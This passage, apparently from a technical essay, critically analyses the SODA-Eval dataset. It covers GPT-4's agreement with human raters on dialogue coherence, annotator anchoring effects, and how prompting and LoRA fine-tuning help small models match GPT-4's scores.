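With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-4 called six dialogues incoherent, but only two of them were among the 12 that people had marked incoherent. In one that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country and reassures their partner that the two of them won't be in different countries, but a few lines later invites the partner to visit them there. People gave this dialogue a 2, and GPT-4 gave it a 5 with no faults.

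GPT-3.5 has a higher correlation for coherence than GPT-4, although it found only one of the 12. For two sets of yes-or-no judgments, Pearson's formula reduces to

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a is the number of dialogues that both the model and the people marked as incoherent, b the number that only the model marked, c the number that only the people marked, and d the rest. GPT-4's counts were 2, 4, 10 and 84, which gives 0.17. GPT-3.5 marked a single dialogue, correctly, so its counts were 1, 0, 11 and 88, which gives 0.27. A developer who wanted to catch contradictions would get little help from either model, and the correlation would point to the one that caught fewer.

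The sample is also very small, so a hit rate of 2 in 12 dialogues is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 45%.

Some of the disagreement wasn't clearly GPT-4's fault. In one dialogue, a speaker wants advice on patenting a catalytic converter they have invented. GPT-4 gave a low score on the grounds that the catalytic converter is not a new invention, which is true but which the annotators hadn't considered. The researchers counted the score as a mistake because the fact is specialist knowledge rather than common sense.

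The human ratings deserve a closer look too. Mendonça and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement as high, at 0.74 for overall quality and 0.70 for coherence. These figures correlate each annotator's scores with the average of all three, and that average includes the annotator's own scores. If any two annotators correlate at w and their scores have the same spread, the correlation of one annotator with the average of k is

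√[(1 + (k − 1)·w) / k]

Three people scoring at random would therefore reach √(1/3), or 0.58. An agreement of 0.74 on overall quality means that two annotators' scores correlated at only about 0.33, and 0.70 on coherence means they correlated at about 0.24.

With w at 0.33, one annotator would correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.40. GPT-4, at 0.38, was only a little worse at predicting the group's opinion than a member of the group would have been. It was still poor at detecting the contradictions that most of the annotators noticed, but the annotators often disagreed about those too.

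Mendonça and colleagues contrast 0.38 with the 0.71 that Claude 1.3 had reached on whole FED conversations with the LLM-Eval prompt. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with the judge. If V is the variance of the dialogues' true quality and E is the variance of the judge's errors, then

correlation = √[V / (V + E)]

A correlation of 0.71 means that the variance of the errors (E) is about as large as the variance in quality (V). If the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.38 when the standard deviation of quality shrank to about two-fifths of its original value. Quality almost certainly varies less in SODA than in FED, because GPT-3.5 wrote every SODA dialogue, whereas FED mixes Mitsuku, Meena and people.

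### Building SODA-Eval

One hundred dialogues were too few for a benchmark, though they were enough to support a criticism. In November 2024, the same researchers published SODA-Eval, which GPT-4 annotated.

GPT-3.5 wrote the SODA dialogues from short stories, each expanding a fact about everyday life. Mendonça and colleagues first removed dialogues in which a speaker seemed to be an animal or an object, using a dictionary database to check whether the speaker's name was a word for a person. This filter removed 4% of the dialogues, including some valid ones, because the database didn't recognise speakers such as "agent" or "driver".

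They then kept the 10,000 longest dialogues, choosing the wordier ones when lengths were equal. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to contradict itself. There was some sign of this in the July experiment, where dialogue length and coherence had a correlation of −0.23, though few of the dialogues were long. The paper says the selected dialogues have six turns or more. A turn here must mean a pair of lines, since the 10,000 dialogues yielded 122,648 scored replies, or about 12 each. The July dialogues averaged four turns, so those in SODA-Eval are considerably longer.

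GPT-4 didn't score the opening line of any dialogue. In trials it had marked opening lines down severely, even when the prompt told it to look only for surface errors.

The list of issues took several rounds to settle. The researchers started from faults they had seen in SODA and from earlier lists, but GPT-4 kept reporting other things. It objected, for instance, when a speaker's pronoun didn't match their name. SODA's makers had swapped many names at random to make them more diverse and had left the pronouns alone. Mendonça and colleagues didn't regard this as a fault, but gave it a category of its own so that they could filter it out. The final list was:

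| Issue | Meaning | Share of 200 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Lacks a behaviour or emotion that the situation calls for | 23.5% |
| Coherence | Contradicts or ignores earlier information | 21.5% |
| Repetition | Repeats earlier information | 9.0% |
| Assumption | Infers something the dialogue doesn't support | 9.0% |
| Common sense | Lacks common knowledge or logic | 8.0% |
| Fluency | Contains typos or grammatical errors | 2.5% |
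| Antisocial | Contains unsafe or inappropriate behaviour | 2.0% |
| Non-textual | Includes narration or stage directions | 1.5% |
| Gender pronoun | Uses a pronoun that doesn't match the name | 0.5% |
| Other | Anything else | 0% |

The shares come from a sample of replies that the researchers later had people check. In that sample, 30.5% of replies had no issue, and some had more than one.

The researchers prompt GPT-4 to find every issue in the reply while ignoring faults in the earlier lines. The prompt lists the issue categories and includes one example of a reply with issues and one without. GPT-4 must describe each issue before giving an overall score from 1 to 5 and a comment of at most 25 words. The researchers chose this order because explaining before rating had worked better in their own trials. This makes sense because GPT-4 writes one token at a time, so the issues it has listed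 are already part of the text it is continuing when it gives the score.

In one dialogue, a hairdresser suggests starting with a shorter cut and adds that they can always go longer if the client changes their mind. GPT-4 rated the reply 2 because a short cut can't be made longer afterwards.

The researchers ran gpt-4-1106-preview at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the probabilities were 60% for a score of 4 and 40% for a score of 3, a temperature of 0.3 would change them to 79% and 21%. This makes the scores steadier than at the normal setting of 1, but still partly random. The work cost about 13 cents per dialogue, or just under a cent per reply.

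The researchers then cleaned up the "Other" category. Many of its entries described offensive behaviour, so they used GPT-4 to identify these and moved them to the new antisocial category. They read the remaining 142 entries themselves and deleted 35% because nothing was wrong with the reply.

### GPT-4's scores

GPT-4 gave about 81% of the replies a 5. Among the rest, a 2 was more common than a 3 or a 4, and a 1 was rare. Replies that got a 4 usually had a minor issue such as low engagement, while those that got a 2 usually had a contradiction or a lapse of common sense. GPT-4 seems to have scored replies high unless they had a serious flaw, and then scored them near the bottom of the scale.

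GPT-4 found no issue in only 74.6% of the replies. At least 6% of all replies, more than 7,000, received the top score even though GPT-4 had found an issue in them. The human annotators' instructions reserved a 5 for replies "without any issues", so the top score didn't mean quite the same thing on the two scales.

Most conversations contain at least one low-scoring reply, even though few replies score low. When Mendonça and colleagues gave each dialogue the score of its worst reply, most dialogues got a 2. This is expected, because if 9% of replies score 2 or less and a dialogue has 12 scored replies, the chance of at least one low score is 1 − 0.91¹², or about 68%.

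### Checking the issues

Ten volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, all graduates working in linguistics or language technology, helped check GPT-4's work. For the list of issues, three of them read each of 200 replies alongside GPT-4's findings and judged whether the findings were right. They accepted the findings 86% of the time on average, with individual annotators ranging from 77% to 91%.

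Cohen's kappa between annotators was only 0.359. If two annotators each accepted 86% of the findings, they would agree 76% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.359 would correspond to actual agreement of about 85%. When one annotator rejected a finding, the other would also reject it less than half the time. These figures are approximate because the annotators used a three-point scale. There is decent evidence that GPT-4 is usually right, but much weaker evidence about which of its findings are wrong.

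The 86% is also an average of very different acceptance rates. By majority vote, the annotators accepted GPT-4's verdict for 92% of the replies in which it had found no issue. They accepted 77% of its findings about coherence, 73% about common sense and 61% about repetition. They accepted all of its findings of antisocial behaviour, fluency errors and narration, but these were few.

Most of GPT-4's errors were therefore false alarms. Mendonça and colleagues argue that false alarms are preferable to missed faults, which is reasonable if a person will review the flagged replies, but less so if the scores go straight into a benchmark.

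GPT-4 also missed some faults. It found no issue in 61 of the sampled replies, but a majority of annotators disagreed about five of them (8%). If that rate holds for all the replies GPT-4 passed, it missed a fault in about 6% of the replies in SODA-Eval, while it flagged 25%. Even if every flagged reply had a fault, GPT-4 would have caught at most about 80% of the faulty ones. The true figure is probably lower, because annotators who have just read that a reply has no issues are less likely to look for one.

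The 61% for repetition comes from 11 of 18 findings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%. The guidelines printed in the paper also define repetition as inferring information that isn't in the dialogue, which is the definition of an assumption. The definition of repetition appears next to fluency. Annotators who followed this text literally would have rejected correct findings of repetition.

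The annotators probably didn't follow it literally. The same mix-up would have made them reject GPT-4's five fluency findings, since a typo isn't a repetition, and they accepted all five. The guidelines also gave examples of each issue, which may have shown them what was meant. A simpler explanation for the 61% is that people disagree about when repetition becomes a fault. In *MEDAL*, repetition was again among the categories on which annotators agreed least.

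### Scores before and after GPT-4's list

Five volunteers also rated 100 replies from 1 to 5, at first seeing only the dialogue and the reply. They then saw the issues GPT-4 had found, but not its score, and could change their ratings.

| Spearman correlation | Before seeing the list | After seeing the list |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the average of all five | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with the annotators' average | 0.73 | 0.82 |

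At 0.73, GPT-4 predicted the group's opinion better than a typical annotator could. By the same formula as before, an agreement of 0.75 among five annotators implies that any two of them correlated at about 0.44, and that one would correlate with the average of the other four at about 0.58.

GPT-4 writes its score immediately after its list of issues, and the score largely follows from the list. The 0.82 is therefore not a second piece of evidence, because annotators had read GPT-4's reasons for its score before the researchers measured whether their ratings had moved towards it. Suppose GPT-4 gives a reply a 2 because of a supposed contradiction, and people give it an average of 4. If three of the five annotators take the contradiction seriously and lower their ratings by two points, the average falls to 2.8. The gap narrows from 2 points to 0.8 whether or not the contradiction is real.

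The procedure could also push annotators in only one direction. Every revision was to a reply where GPT-4 had found an issue, and most revisions lowered the score. When GPT-4 missed a fault, its list was empty, so the annotators had no reason to look again. Only two revisions moved away from GPT-4's score, both when an annotator dropped from 3 to 1 and GPT-4 had given a 2.

Later experiments show how strong this kind of influence can be. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label the themes of 200 quotations from community conversations, either with suggestions from the same version of GPT-4 or without them. They measured GPT-4's accuracy by its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that it found. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 when compared with labels people chose without its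 suggestions, and 0.79 when compared with labels people chose after seeing them.

The annotators also agreed more with each other when they saw suggestions. All five backed 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 28% to 38% with them, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. The rise from 0.75 to 0.86 among the SODA-Eval annotators may therefore also reflect little more than their having all read the same list.

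Even experts seem to be influenced by seeing GPT-4's labels. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied four policy experts who were assigning topics to interview transcripts. The experts chose 44% of GPT-4's labels when working alone and 71% when they could see those labels.

Still, people do overlook faults, and a list can help them notice. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), when annotators reconsidered whether texts were consistent, 69.3% of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one annotator had found a fault that another had missed. Some of the lower ratings in SODA-Eval are probably corrections of this kind. Mendonça and colleagues suggest this too, because the largest changes came with contradictions, which take the most effort to spot. But their design can't distinguish annotators who noticed a real fault from those who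 simply went along with the list. Mixing some invented faults into the lists would have helped distinguish them, because if ratings fell just as far for invented faults, the lists must have swayed the annotators.

### Why 0.38 and 0.73 differ

Within a few months, the same researchers reported that GPT-4's judgments correlated with people's at 0.38 in one study and 0.73 in another, on dialogues from the same collection. The two 95% intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both studies used the same model, gpt-4-1106-preview, at the same temperature and within weeks of each other.

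Differences in the human ratings explain part of the gap. The July experiment had three annotators, who agreed with each other less than SODA-Eval's five did. It also rounded their average down to a whole number, so ratings of 5, 5 and 4 counted the same as three 4s. If two annotators correlate at 0.33, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.59, compared with about 0.80 for the five SODA-Eval annotators. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability raises 0.38 to 0.49 and 0.73 to 0.82, which still leaves a large difference.

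The choice of replies may also have raised the correlation. Nearly 70% of the 200 replies checked for issues had at least one, compared with 25% in SODA-Eval as a whole. If the 100 replies that people scored had a similar mix, the variance of GPT-4's scores would have been about 1.8 times as large as in the full dataset. Under the usual correction for a restricted range, a correlation of 0.73 in such a sample corresponds to about 0.62 in the full dataset. The paper doesn't give the mix for those 100 replies, so 0.62 is a guess.

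This leaves the prompt and the task, which changed together. GPT-4 only had to give scores under the July prompts, but the SODA-Eval prompt had it look for faults first, which changed its behaviour. It judged 94 of 100 dialogues coherent with the researchers' July prompt, but found at least one seriously flawed reply in most dialogues with the SODA-Eval prompt. The contrast is striking even though the SODA-Eval dialogues were longer and the flaws included more than incoherence.

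The task changed from judging a whole dialogue to judging one reply. On the older datasets, GPT-4 had agreed with people better on whole dialogues (0.669) than on single replies (0.564), but a bad conversation in those datasets was often bad throughout. In a SODA dialogue, the problem may be a single line that conflicts with another several lines away, and a judge has to find it among lines that are individually fine. People must also decide how much one bad line should count against an otherwise good conversation.

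The task probably matters more than the prompt. The judges in *MEDAL* also had to mark faults before giving an overall score. They included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and o3, yet their agreement with people was only 0.45 to 0.48 on whole dialogues from newer chatbots. That test covered six languages and used different annotators, so it isn't conclusive. Running the SODA-Eval prompt on the 100 July dialogues would be a cleaner test.

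The 0.73 is the more relevant figure for small models because they score single replies in SODA-Eval. GPT-4's false alarms are too few to explain why small models at first agreed only weakly with it. They matter more once a small model is trained on GPT-4's scores, because it will learn the false alarms too.

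## 2024: how closely small models match GPT-4 without further training

Before training any model on GPT-4's scores, Mendonça and colleagues had six small instruction-tuned models score SODA-Eval's 12,237 test replies, which came from a fairly recent chatbot. The six were Google's Flan-T5-xl, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they tested UniEval, the older T5-based judge, and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

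| Judge | Parameters | ρ with GPT-4 | r with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 0.119 | 0.133 |
| UniEval | not stated | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.297 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | undisclosed | 0.298 | 0.342 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0.305 | 0.334 |

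Even the best of these correlations is weak. Suppose GPT-4 and a small model each decide only whether a reply deserves a 5. Out of 1,000 SODA-Eval replies, GPT-4 would mark down about 193. A small model that marks down 78 replies, including 47 of those 193, has a correlation of 0.30 with GPT-4. It misses three-quarters of the replies that GPT-4 marked down, and its verdicts match GPT-4's 82% of the time, barely more than the 81% it would get by giving every reply a 5. A model that marks down 247 replies, including 99 of the 193, also has a correlation of 0.30. It catches half of the replies that GPT-4 marked down, but most of the replies it marks down are ones GPT-4 gave a 5.

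### Shorter instructions than GPT-4's

The small models were told they were expert evaluators and asked for a score from 1 to 5, with a comment of at most 25 words. Up to five examples could follow, first the two from GPT-4's prompt and then replies from the training data. Unlike GPT-4, the small models were not given a list of issue types or told to describe issues before scoring.

Without the list, a small model could not know everything GPT-4 would count as a fault. For example, GPT-4 often marked replies such as "ok" or "sure" as unengaging, but a sensible judge could consider them good answers. The short prompt also mentions the score before the comment, so a model that answers in that order loses the benefit GPT-4 got from explaining first.

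Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference in prompts. GPT-3.5 had the short prompt too, so its comparison with the small models is fair. The paper doesn't report how well any of them agree with GPT-4 when given GPT-4's full prompt.

The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes a model's scores repeatable but discards the probabilities behind them. A model that gives a 5 a probability of 55% and a 2 a probability of 45% outputs 5, just as it would if the 5 had a probability of 100%. The weighted average from G-Eval would be 3.65. Since most replies in SODA-Eval deserve a 5, a model may often give the 5 a narrow lead for a flawed reply and a wider lead for a good one, and greedy decoding would score both replies 5.

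Each correlation for a prompted model is the best of up to six results, with zero to five examples in the prompt, which inflates the models' scores. The paper doesn't say which number of examples gave the best result or mention choosing it on separate data. If six settings were equally good and their correlations varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would be about 0.025 too high on average. UniEval takes no examples, so its correlation isn't inflated in this way. The paper's discussion also gives Phi-3-mini's correlation without further training as 0.284, which matches neither figure in the paper's table. It may come from another setting or an earlier run.

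### Why agreement is weak

GPT-4 gave four-fifths of the replies a 5, so a judge's agreement with it depends mainly on identifying the fifth that GPT-4 scored lower. This is hard because the faults are rarely visible in a single line. In one dialogue, a speaker demands Meriah's baseball. When Meriah refuses, the speaker pleads to have it "just for a little while". Meriah replies that you can't take things from people without asking first. GPT-4 gave this reply a 3 because the speaker had just asked.

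Every line in the exchange is fluent and about the baseball. To find the fault, a judge has to recognise the plea as a request and notice that it conflicts with Meriah's complaint. One could also defend Meriah, since the conversation began with a demand. UniEval's results are consistent with such faults being harder to detect. Its scores had a correlation with human judgements of 0.32 on single replies from FED and 0.33 on DSTC10 replies, but a correlation with GPT-4's judgements of only 0.13 on SODA-Eval. The harder faults may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison also changed from human judgements to GPT-4's.

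Mendonça and colleagues also read the comments that four of the models wrote about 200 replies. They counted a comment as valid if it was fluent and named every issue that GPT-4 had found and human annotators had accepted.

| Judge | Valid comments on flawed replies | Same, ignoring engagement | Valid comments on all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 27% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 28% | 62% | 42% |
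| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 64% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 68% | 49% |

GPT-4 found an engagement issue in 47 of the 139 flawed replies, or 34%. Ignoring engagement raised the share of valid comments by 32 to 35 percentage points, so the models must have missed nearly all of these issues, as one would expect when their prompt never mentioned engagement. These misses probably affected the correlations less than the comments, because GPT-4 often took off only one point for poor engagement. The models also missed many contradictions and lapses of common sense, for which GPT-4 took off more points.

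The table also implies that Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B wrote valid comments on nearly all of the 61 replies without issues, compared with about 79% for GPT-3.5 and 74% for Qwen1.5-4B. Phi-3-mini was therefore no better than Qwen1.5-4B at naming faults, but did better on replies that had none. The invalid comments could be false alarms or garbled text. If they were mostly false alarms, they would explain much of Qwen's lower correlation, because about three-quarters of the replies in SODA-Eval have no issues.

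The researchers also used BLEU-4 to measure how many words the models' comments shared with GPT-4's. Phi-3-mini scored 21.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.1, although the two models wrote valid comments equally often. BLEU is as poorly suited to comments as it is to chat replies.

Random variation in GPT-4's scores also lowers the correlations. Mendonça and colleagues didn't report how closely GPT-4 reproduces its own scores on SODA-Eval, so the highest correlation a small model could reach is unknown. But this variation can't explain most of the disagreement. If the reliability of GPT-4's scores were 0.65, roughly what Zhang and colleagues found in 2023, correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.30 only to 0.37. Reaching 0.73, GPT-4's own correlation with people, would require a reliability of 0.17, which would mean that GPT-4 scored almost at random.

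The missing reliability figure matters for later work too, because other researchers have reused these scores. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), which describes the twelfth Dialogue System Technology Challenge, lists SODA-Eval among its test data and says that people validated each of GPT-4's assessments, although they had checked only a small sample.

Small models can do much better when the question has a clearer answer. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a benchmark of memory in long dialogues, tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o as judges of whether models had answered 240 questions correctly. Qwen3-8B agreed with experts 93% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with them 99% of the time. Qwen3-8B is also a newer model, so the easier task may not fully explain its high agreement.

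### A three-way tie

Llama-3-8B has the highest Spearman correlation and GPT-3.5 the highest Pearson correlation, but the results aren't enough to conclude that either is better than Phi-3-mini. Fisher's method gives 95% intervals for Spearman's ρ of 0.288 to 0.321 for Llama-3-8B, 0.282 to 0.314 for GPT-3.5 and 0.280 to 0.313 for Phi-3-mini.

When judges score the same replies, the difference between them can be real even if their intervals overlap, because an unusual sample affects them all. The margin of error for the gap between two judges depends on how closely they agree with each other, which the paper doesn't report. If Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini correlated with each other at 0.5, the margin would be about ±0.017, twice the gap of 0.008. They would have to correlate at nearly 0.9 for a gap that small to be reliable.

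These margins are too narrow because the replies come from only about 1,000 dialogues. A standard correction, called the design effect, multiplies the variance of an estimate by

1 + (m − 1)·c

where m is the number of replies per dialogue and c measures how alike the replies in one dialogue are, from 0 to 1. With 12 replies per dialogue and c = 0.1, the variance is 2.1 times as large and the margin grows from ±0.016 to ±0.023. In the extreme case, where c = 1 and each dialogue counts as a single observation, the margin is ±0.057. The true value of c is unknown, but any correction makes the tie harder to break. The gap of 0.069 between Phi-3-mini and Qwen1.5-4B is reliable unless c is close to 1.

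GPT-3.5 was no better than the two strongest small models on this test. With a short prompt, its agreement with GPT-4 was low, and a developer using it that way could have switched to Phi-3-mini, which is free, and lost little or none of that agreement.

### Model size

The three Qwen1.5 models are the best ones for comparing sizes because they belong to one series. The correlation rises by 0.02 from 0.5 to 1.8 billion parameters, which is hard to distinguish from noise after accounting for shared dialogues. It then rises by 0.11 from 1.8 to 4 billion, a clear improvement.

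Across different model series, size is a poor predictor of agreement with GPT-4. Phi-3-mini does much better than Qwen1.5-4B and has more than three times the correlation of Flan-T5-xl, although all three have 3 to 4 billion parameters. It also matches Llama-3-8B, which is twice as large.

Part of a model's size is its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and contributes little to the model's reasoning. *Introducing Qwen1.5* (Qwen team, 2024) lists 3.1 billion parameters outside this table for the 4B model. Phi-3-mini has a much smaller vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, which leaves about 3.6 or 3.7 billion parameters outside its table. Phi-3-mini is therefore effectively larger, but by less than 20%, which seems too little to explain the difference in agreement.

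Doubling model size also gave no consistent benefit on older replies, where human scores were the standard. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.504 on single FED replies, and Phi-3-mini's was 0.449. On DSTC10 replies, Phi-3-mini had the higher correlation, 0.331 to 0.308. FED has fewer than 400 replies, so the margin of error for each model's correlation there is about ±0.08.

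### Instruction data or pretraining?

Mendonça and colleagues suggest that Phi-3-mini judges better than Qwen1.5-4B and Flan-T5-xl because it had better instruction data. This could be true, but the models also differ in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their developers describe the training as follows:

| Model | Pretraining | Text written by models | Later training |
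|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.3 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages | Already part of pretraining | Selected examples, then preferences between answers |
| Qwen1.5-4B | About 3 trillion tokens; the first Qwen used web pages, books, encyclopedias and code | About 2,000 tool-use examples in the first Qwen | Preferences between answers; instruction data not described |
| Flan-T5-xl | A version of T5 adapted to continue text | None listed | 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks |

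Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two stages of pretraining. The first used mostly web pages, filtered for "educational level", to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined a more heavily filtered selection of these pages with text written by other language models, and was meant to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills. Microsoft removed some facts, such as the results of individual football matches, to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning. The instruction data covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, conversation and safety, but Microsoft doesn't say how many examples it contained.

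Less is known about Qwen1.5. Its release post doesn't describe the training data, and the figure of 3 trillion tokens comes from the report on the next series, *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the first Qwen models, which learned largely from English and Chinese text. Their instruction data favoured natural conversations and excluded examples built from prompt templates. The developers also mixed instruction data into the pretraining text, so the two explanations can't be fully separated even within one model.

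For Flan-T5, Google researchers rewrote existing language datasets as instructions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that instruction data alone can make a large difference. The researchers trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on four collections of instruction data and tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With examples in the prompt, the versions scored 31.1%, 34.1%, 34.8% and 52.4%, so the differences came from the instruction data and how the researchers presented it.

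However, Flan-T5-xl, the worst judge on SODA-Eval, was trained on the collection that reached 52.4%. Instruction data that works well for exams is evidently not enough to make a model a good judge. The output format may have been part of the problem, because Flan-T5-xl consistently failed to write explanations. A Flan-T5 model of the same size had done well in the 2023 tests by Huynh and colleagues, where it didn't have to write anything.

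There is also evidence that better pretraining helps. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2-1.5B scored 56.5% on MMLU, about the same as Qwen1.5-4B at 56.1%, with less than half the parameters. It was trained on 7 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, with more code and mathematics. But when Yang and colleagues relaxed their quality filter to get 12 trillion tokens, the resulting model was not significantly better than one trained on 7 trillion.

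The judges' correlations with GPT-4 roughly follow their general ability, as measured by the MMLU scores that developers published:

| Judge | MMLU | ρ with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 39.2% | 0.100 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 46.8% | 0.119 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 52.4% | 0.093 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 56.1% | 0.228 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.5% | 0.305 |
| Phi-3-mini | 68.8% | 0.297 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4% | 0.298 |

Across the seven models, MMLU scores and Spearman correlations have a correlation of 0.92. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.55 to 0.99, and the developers tested their models in somewhat different ways. Still, Phi-3-mini judges about as well as its MMLU score would predict. Whatever raised that score probably also made it a better judge, and nothing in the table suggests that instruction data was the main cause.

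Phi-3-mini also stayed ahead of Qwen1.5-4B after Mendonça and colleagues trained both on the same GPT-4 scores. If the original instruction data were the main difference between the models, this shared training might have closed much of the gap. Pretraining therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as the instruction data, though the result doesn't settle the question because both models kept what they had learned from that data.

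Phi-3-mini may also have picked up some of GPT-4's preferences from the model-written text it was trained on, if GPT-4 or its relatives wrote any of it. Microsoft doesn't name the models that did. Phi-3-mini would then agree with GPT-4 without necessarily being a better judge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini was also closer than Qwen1.5-4B to human ratings. Its lead in Spearman correlation was 0.13 on FED and 0.12 on DSTC10, compared with 0.07 on SODA-Eval.

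To separate the causes, researchers could train the pretrained versions of Phi-3-mini and Qwen1.5-4B on each set of instruction data separately, then test the four resulting judges with the same prompt. If Qwen's correlation with GPT-4 rose from about 0.23 to 0.30 with Phi's instruction data, that data would explain the gap. If it stayed at 0.23 and Phi remained near 0.30 with either set, the cause would be pretraining or architecture. Neither company has published its instruction data, but training both models on the same public collection would at least show how much of the gap remains.

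Separating the effects of pretraining from those of architecture would require training models from scratch, which Microsoft has done on a smaller scale. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) compares models with the same architecture trained on web text alone, on mostly model-written text, and on a mixture of the two. The model-written part included about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on common sense, daily activities and how people think, which are also the subjects of many SODA dialogues. For *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the researchers started from the same partly trained models and kept the number of additional tokens fixed. Repeating model-written text more often helped more than adding new web text. The researchers didn't test the models from these experiments as judges of dialogue.

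## 2024 onwards: training small models to judge

A short prompt doesn't fully specify what GPT-4 marks as a fault. Mendonça and colleagues addressed this by training small models on GPT-4's scores, which raised the best Spearman correlation with GPT-4 from about 0.30 to 0.59. Agreement with people rose much less, and other trained judges show a similar gap.

### Fine-tuning on teacher scores

The researchers split SODA-Eval by dialogue into 85,876 replies for training, 24,535 for validation and 12,237 for testing, so no test conversation appeared in training. GPT-4's scores for the training set cost about $800.

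The model receives a dialogue history and a reply, and the target is GPT-4's short explanation with its score. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ ln p(tᵢ | c, r, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where c is the history, r is the reply and the tᵢ are the tokens of the target. Suppose GPT-4 gave a 2. If the model gives the token "2" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 60%, it adds only 0.5. The models went through the training set three times.

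This loss isn't ideal for learning to score. A 25-word comment has perhaps 30 tokens and the score has one, so most of the loss comes from predicting GPT-4's wording. The loss also ignores how far apart the scores are. If the right score is 2 and a model gives it a 10% probability, the loss is the same whether the other 90% is on 3 or on 5.

Updating every parameter also takes far more memory than running the model. At full precision, or four bytes each, Llama-3-8B's parameters fill 32 gigabytes. A standard training method stores three more numbers per parameter, which adds 96 gigabytes. The researchers used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables called weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and m columns, LoRA uses

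W′ = W + (α/k) · B · A

where B has d rows and k columns, and A has k rows and m columns. Only A and B change. The rank k was 8, and α, which scales the addition, was 32. A matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns has 9.4 million parameters, while its A and B together have about 49,000, or 0.5%. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. This is how training fits on one graphics card.

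### Agreement with GPT-4 after training

| Model | ρ before training | ρ after training | r after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.100 | 0.364 | 0.387 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.119 | 0.413 | 0.436 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.305 | 0.524 | 0.563 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.297 | 0.594 | 0.629 |

The smallest trained model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, beat every untrained one, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which is 16 times its size. But Flan-T5-xl, with 3 billion parameters, still finished below the untrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B after training.

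The paper's text gives 0.594 as Phi-3-mini's Pearson correlation, but in its table that figure is the Spearman correlation.

Suppose again that GPT-4 and a small model each mark down 193 of 1,000 replies. At a correlation of 0.30, 84 replies are marked down by both. At 0.594, 130 are. The trained model would mark down two-thirds of the replies that GPT-4 marked down, instead of 44%, but a third of the replies it marked down would still be ones that GPT-4 gave a 5.

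Within the Qwen series, training raised agreement with GPT-4 by 0.26 to 0.29 at every size, so the larger models kept their lead. Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B had been tied before training, but Phi-3-mini gained 0.30 and Llama-3-8B gained 0.22, which left Phi-3-mini ahead by 0.07. That gap is too large to be explained by the sample of test replies. However, each model was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

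Some of the gain from training may only make up for the short prompt, which lacked GPT-4's list of issue types. For example, if an untrained Phi-3-mini reached 0.45 with GPT-4's full prompt, the longer prompt alone would have provided half of the apparent benefit of training.

The training data also contains a surplus of 5s, so a model that is uncertain about a reply minimises this loss by leaning towards 5. Greedy decoding then outputs a 5.

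### Explanations before and after

The researchers checked the trained models' comments on the same 200 replies as before, 139 of which had at least one issue. A comment still had to name every issue to count as valid.

| Model | Valid on flawed replies, before | After | Ignoring engagement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 27% | 49% | 62% | 77% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 28% | 41% | 62% | 68% |
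| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 40% | 64% | 69% |

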